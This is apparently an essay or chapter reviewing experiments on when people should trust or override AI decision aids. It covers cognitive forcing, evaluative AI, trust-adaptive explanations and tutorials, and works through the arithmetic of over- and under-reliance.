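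When people overrule an AI, they often cause more mistakes than they correct. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read both passages and explanations were about 3.3 times as likely to reject GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts as its right ones. At GPT-3.5's accuracy, that ratio had to exceed 3.5 for their rejections to correct more mistakes than they caused. The group was small, so the slight shortfall could be chance. The ratio would have to be far higher with a current model that rarely misjudged such claims. Skilled people can improve on an AI's answers, however. In the bird experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people with an AI's help did better than the AI alone, so they must have corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

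The case for cultivating distrust is poor when someone uses an accurate system and can only accept or override its answers. Distrust would mostly produce under-reliance, as algorithm aversion does. Defenders of distrust can reply that such a user is in an unusually bad position.

### Checking, unequal costs and other people's interests

A user who doubts an output can check it instead of overriding it. The user with the 98% system would doubt about 130 of 1,000 outputs, and 12 of those would be wrong. A doubted output has about a 9% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for outputs in general. That is far too low to justify reversing the answer but may be high enough to justify ordering another test. If each check settles the question, she finds one mistake for every 11 checks. Checking every output would find all 20 mistakes but would take 50 checks for each one.

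This reply makes the argument much easier to defend, because a doubt no longer has to be 49 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right. If doubt is even slightly more likely when the system is wrong, checking doubted outputs will on average find more errors than checking the same number at random. Whether a check is worthwhile then depends on how much work it takes. But users need something to check the output against, which the hotline screeners had and many officials don't. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* proposes that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of asking users to judge its explanations. An official could learn from such testing how often to expect mistakes, but not which particular answers are wrong.

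The calculation also changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that a system reports no sign of sepsis, and that wrongly accepting this report does *k* times as much harm as giving a healthy patient unnecessary treatment. The required ratio is then *p*/[(1 − *p*)*k*], where *p* is the share of such reports that are right:

| Share of reports that are right | Required ratio if mistakes cost the same | Required ratio if accepting a wrong report is 10 times as costly |
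|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 98% | 49 | 4.9 |

When the two errors are unequally harmful, as in the last column, the user whose doubts have a ratio of 5 does slightly better by acting on them even when 98% of the reports are right. A required ratio below 1 means that a doctor should treat the patient even if her doubts carry no information, which suggests that the hospital shouldn't use those reports to withhold treatment. If unnecessary treatment were the worse error, as it could be with a dangerous operation, a doctor would need a better reason to override the system than the figures for equally harmful errors imply.

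Neither reply helps the insurer's customer. She has nothing to override, and a more accurate score might leave her worse off, since accuracy measures only how well a prediction matches what happens, not who benefits from knowing it. The calculation therefore doesn't address her reasons for distrust.

Her distrust still disadvantages other people. Paaßen and colleagues themselves ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their hesitation, if healthy distrust includes hesitation that nobody can fully justify. They answer that, given the history of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI because it gives people time to learn about a proposal and decide whether they want it. That is reasonable for the insurance score, where delay mainly costs the insurer money, but much less so for a sepsis system that would save lives,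 where delay harms patients.

Distrust is easier to defend when it comes with questions someone could answer. The insurer's customer could ask whether the company earns more when scores are high, who hears appeals, and what happens to people the software wrongly scores as high-risk. Her distrust should fade if the insurer gives good answers and keeps its word, but if it refuses to answer, she has better grounds for distrust than she had at the start.

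## Attempts to make users more critical

Doubting a system improves a user's decisions only if she doubts mainly its wrong outputs. Researchers have tried to encourage this by changing when people see the system's advice, what they see with it and what they learn beforehand. Any of these methods can seem to work when it hasn't, because over-reliance also falls when people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

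### Thinking before seeing the advice

Hospitals have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors reconsider a first impression. These measures are called cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the system.

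They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In three forcing designs, they had to do something first:

- make their own decision, which they could then change
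- wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the picture
- click a button to ask for the suggestion.

The researchers first analysed the three forcing designs together as one category, then compared them with each other and found no significant differences. These are the combined results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
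| Accuracy on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Over-reliance fell by 16 points. Buçinca and colleagues didn't report under-reliance, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. On the others, people were right only if they agreed with it, and their accuracy there must have been about

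(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72%

with immediate advice, and 67% by the same sum with forcing. So under-reliance probably rose from about 28% to 33%. The gap between accepting right and wrong suggestions still grew, from about 8 points to 19, which suggests that forcing improved discrimination and didn't just lower agreement. Overall accuracy hardly moved because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones.

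Even with the forcing designs, people did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who worked without any AI. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not reliable. Across all the designs, people caught the AI's mistakes most often with the systems they trusted and liked least. A hospital that chooses software by staff preference could end up with the product whose mistakes staff miss most often.

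Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by their need for cognition, or liking for effortful thought. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard, and so might widen the gap between the two groups. On the full decision, forcing raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. But on the first choice, accuracy rose in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. This weakens the evidence for unequal benefits. Only people high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

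Deciding first may be a bigger drawback for experts. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which radiologists who had already made a decision were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Once radiologists have committed to a diagnosis, they have a reason to defend it.

### Questions about the system's work

Another way to make people think is to ask them about what the system has done. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. An AI showed 214 people its plan and then a draft based on the plan. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step, and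 another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The paper's abstract says that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered it over-relied less than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Under-reliance didn't differ reliably between any of the groups. The question about assumptions led to the highest accuracy in the simple comparison, but in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it lowered the odds of a correct verdict by more than half compared with clicking "Proceed". People thought the "what if" question was more helpful, even though those who answered it over-relied more.

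*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a better result from having the AI ask users questions. People first made decisions with ordinary AI support, then with the questions added. With the questions, they followed more of the AI's right suggestions and fewer of its wrong ones. Some of this improvement could be due to practice, since the questions always came second.

The same study found that people relied on the system more when it showed its confidence. That is an improvement only if the extra reliance is on correct outputs. A confidence score can also fail to warn people. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs, the AI showed its confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better than with the explanation alone.

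### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, thinks the recommendation itself is the problem. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses which possibilities to explore and the system supplies evidence for and against each, rather than recommending an answer and then justifying it. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could see which findings fitted it and which didn't, then do the same for influenza. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions on a large scale.

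Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the proposal with 302 people. Each judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six facts about each house. The system calculated how strongly each fact counted for or against a price level. For a fact *x* and a possible answer *h*, this "weight of evidence" is

log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

If air conditioning is twice as common among high-priced houses as among others, finding it in a house doubles the odds that the price is high, and its weight is log 2. A fact that is less common among high-priced houses than among others has a negative weight, so it counts against a high price.

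The experiment was designed so that the model was wrong about half the houses. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about that answer. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which answer it concerned. A third group saw the evidence about all three answers and no recommendation.

| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gap between accepting right and wrong answers |
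|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 8.3 points |
| Evidence only, answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence on every answer | 53.3% | 24.4% | 22.3 points |

Hiding the model's answer only made people agree with it less, lowering over-reliance by 20 points but raising under-reliance by 23. Showing evidence with every answer lowered over-reliance just as much but raised under-reliance by less than seven points, so people became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The evidence didn't slow them down, as each group took about 18 minutes.

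This is one of the clearest improvements in discrimination from any method, but it was measured with a system that was wrong half the time. Suppose the same changes occurred in a task with two possible answers. By the accuracy rule, the gain from accepting fewer mistakes would outweigh the loss from rejecting more right answers only if the system was right less than about 76% of the time. With a more accurate system, the method would help only if accepting a mistake was worse than rejecting a right answer.

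Evidence can also mislead people when the system makes no recommendation. In a follow-up, Le and colleagues asked a smaller group to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The system was right about 15 of the 20 strangers from whom he drew the four. He scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25:

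| Help | Average error | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on both sides, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is closest to Miller's proposal and has the worst score, though the differences in error could be due to chance. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence in every round, even though they could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. Kornowicz didn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance, so people may have become more discerning without it showing in their scores. They also made only four decisions each, which gave them little time to learn how to use the evidence.

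Measuring only accuracy can also miss a benefit. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used signal detection theory to compare recommendations with Miller's approach in an experiment with 290 people. Performance was the same with both, but people given recommendations required less evidence before reaching a judgement. This changed their mix of mistakes, which matters when one kind does more harm than another. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

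### Responding to how much the user trusts the system

The methods so far treat every user alike, although a suspicious user and a complacent one need opposite kinds of help. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, built a system that responded to each user's current level of trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in the same way:

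1. They gave their own answer.
2. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change theirs.
3. They learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When a user's trust was below 5, the AI added reasons for its next answer. When it was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. The researchers had found that trust affected doctors' decisions when the AI disagreed with them. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

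Supporting explanations shown at moments of low trust reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, and counter-explanations shown at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Neither reduction came with an equal rise in the opposite error, so the method did more than push people towards or away from the AI's answer. The reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance and the improvement of up to 20% in accuracy highlighted in the paper's abstract are the best results from two different comparisons, the first at moments of low trust and the second at moments of high trust. Both figures exclude the many cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. "Inappropriate reliance" is also the sum of two error rates, so it can reach 200%.

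Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations sometimes did harm when trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people study counter-explanations less closely when these always appear.

Over-reliance also fell when the AI asked people whose trust was high to consider its advice carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds didn't reduce under-reliance. Extra time may be enough for people who trust the AI too much, but those who trust it too little apparently need a reason to reconsider.

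Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Under-reliance when trust was low fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance when trust was high fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy at those moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the main analysis kept only the moments when their trust was low or high. Because the explanations could affect later trust, those moments may have involved different kinds of people or problems in each group, even though people were assigned to groups at random. Some of the improvement could come from these differences.

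The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every decision, which a busy doctor would soon refuse to do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of answers and mistakes instead, but their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only 0.51. People in the experiment also learned whether their trust was deserved by seeing the right answer after each case, which most workplaces can't provide.

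Even a perfect measurement of a user's trust wouldn't establish whether that trust was warranted. A novice who rates an excellent system at 9 may be right to follow it, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. A vendor could also use the same technique in its own interest, by reassuring doubtful customers and leaving out the counter-explanations.

### Tutorials and warnings

Training tries to make people more critical before they start. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers and advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Everyone answered six questions, then four, then six more. For half the people, the middle four were a tutorial that showed the right answer after each question and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI gave bad advice on two of the four, so people also saw that it could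 fail.

The tutorial had no significant effect overall, on accuracy or on either kind of error. He and colleagues then looked separately at people who had misjudged their own scores in the first six questions:

| | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Had overrated themselves, before tutorial | 29% | 24% |
| The same people, after | 52% | 36% |
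| Had underrated themselves, before tutorial | 72% | 68% |
| The same people, after | 30% | 45% |

Those who had overrated themselves seemed to improve on both measures, though not significantly by the paper's standard. Those who had underrated themselves became much worse on both, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Learning they were better than they thought may have made these people overconfident, He and colleagues suggest, or seeing the AI's mistakes may have put them off its advice. Being put off the AI's advice can't explain why they also gave in to wrong advice more often.

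Luck is a simpler explanation. People counted as underrating themselves if they scored higher than they guessed, so this group would include many who had been lucky on the first six questions. With or without a tutorial, their scores would tend to fall on the next six, and the scores of people who had overrated themselves would tend to rise. The before-and-after analysis by He and colleagues included only people who took the tutorial, so it can't separate the tutorial's effect from the effect of luck. The safest conclusion is that about ten minutes of training on a few mistakes did little.

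More specific warnings may work better. In an experiment by Chiang and a colleague, described by He and colleagues, a short lesson explained that a model can perform worse on data unlike the data it learned from. People then over-relied less on the model in such cases. In another experiment by the same pair, a lesson on machine learning reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but didn't change how much others relied on the model. A warning about unfamiliar data comes closer to producing warranted distrust than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because people learn from it which outputs to doubt. For example, a hospital could tell its doctors that a sepsis system had learned only from adults. It would also need to check that they didn't become too wary of the system's results for adults.

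Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which teaching clinicians about common errors of judgement improved their diagnoses less than interrupting them as they made a decision. The AI Act's awareness requirement relies on the first, weaker approach.

### Who does the extra work

Most of these methods require users to spend more time or thought to make up for the system's mistakes. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications a day with a system that is right about 95 of them, and her employer adds a 30-second wait to each, or 50 minutes a day. If the wait had the same effects as forcing had on the choice of ingredient, she would accept about one fewer wrong output a day (16% of five) and reject about five more right ones (5% of 95). That could be worthwhile if a bad loan costs much more than a refused good one, but the officer would have to make the extra effort, and some applicants who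 would have repaid would be refused.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, similarly notes that evaluative AI takes more effort because users must weigh evidence, and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. It therefore recommends evaluative AI for experts who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result. Many of the people who oversee predictive systems, such as hotline screeners with calls waiting, are accountable but don't have that time.

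Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save effort, but like the proposal to explain only high-confidence advice, it requires a way to predict when the system is likely to be wrong. A developer who can predict this could also withhold the recommendation in those cases or send the cases to a second person. Developers can also take on some of the work by making explanations easier to check or by finding and publishing the kinds of cases their system gets wrong.

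These experiments don't show whether the gains last. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes, He and colleagues' about half an hour and Ghosh and colleagues' about an hour. People who use a pause to think on the first day may no longer do so by the third week. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, constant explanations produced weaker results, which suggests that people can tire of a prompt within 30 problems.

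Effects could also grow if people learn from the extra effort. Kornowicz describes a study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more about the task. Someone who knows more has better grounds for doubting an output, and keeps that knowledge when the prompts stop. To find out whether the effects grow or shrink over time, a hospital could make a random half of its doctors pause each time they use the system for several months, then compare how often each half accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones in the first and last weeks.
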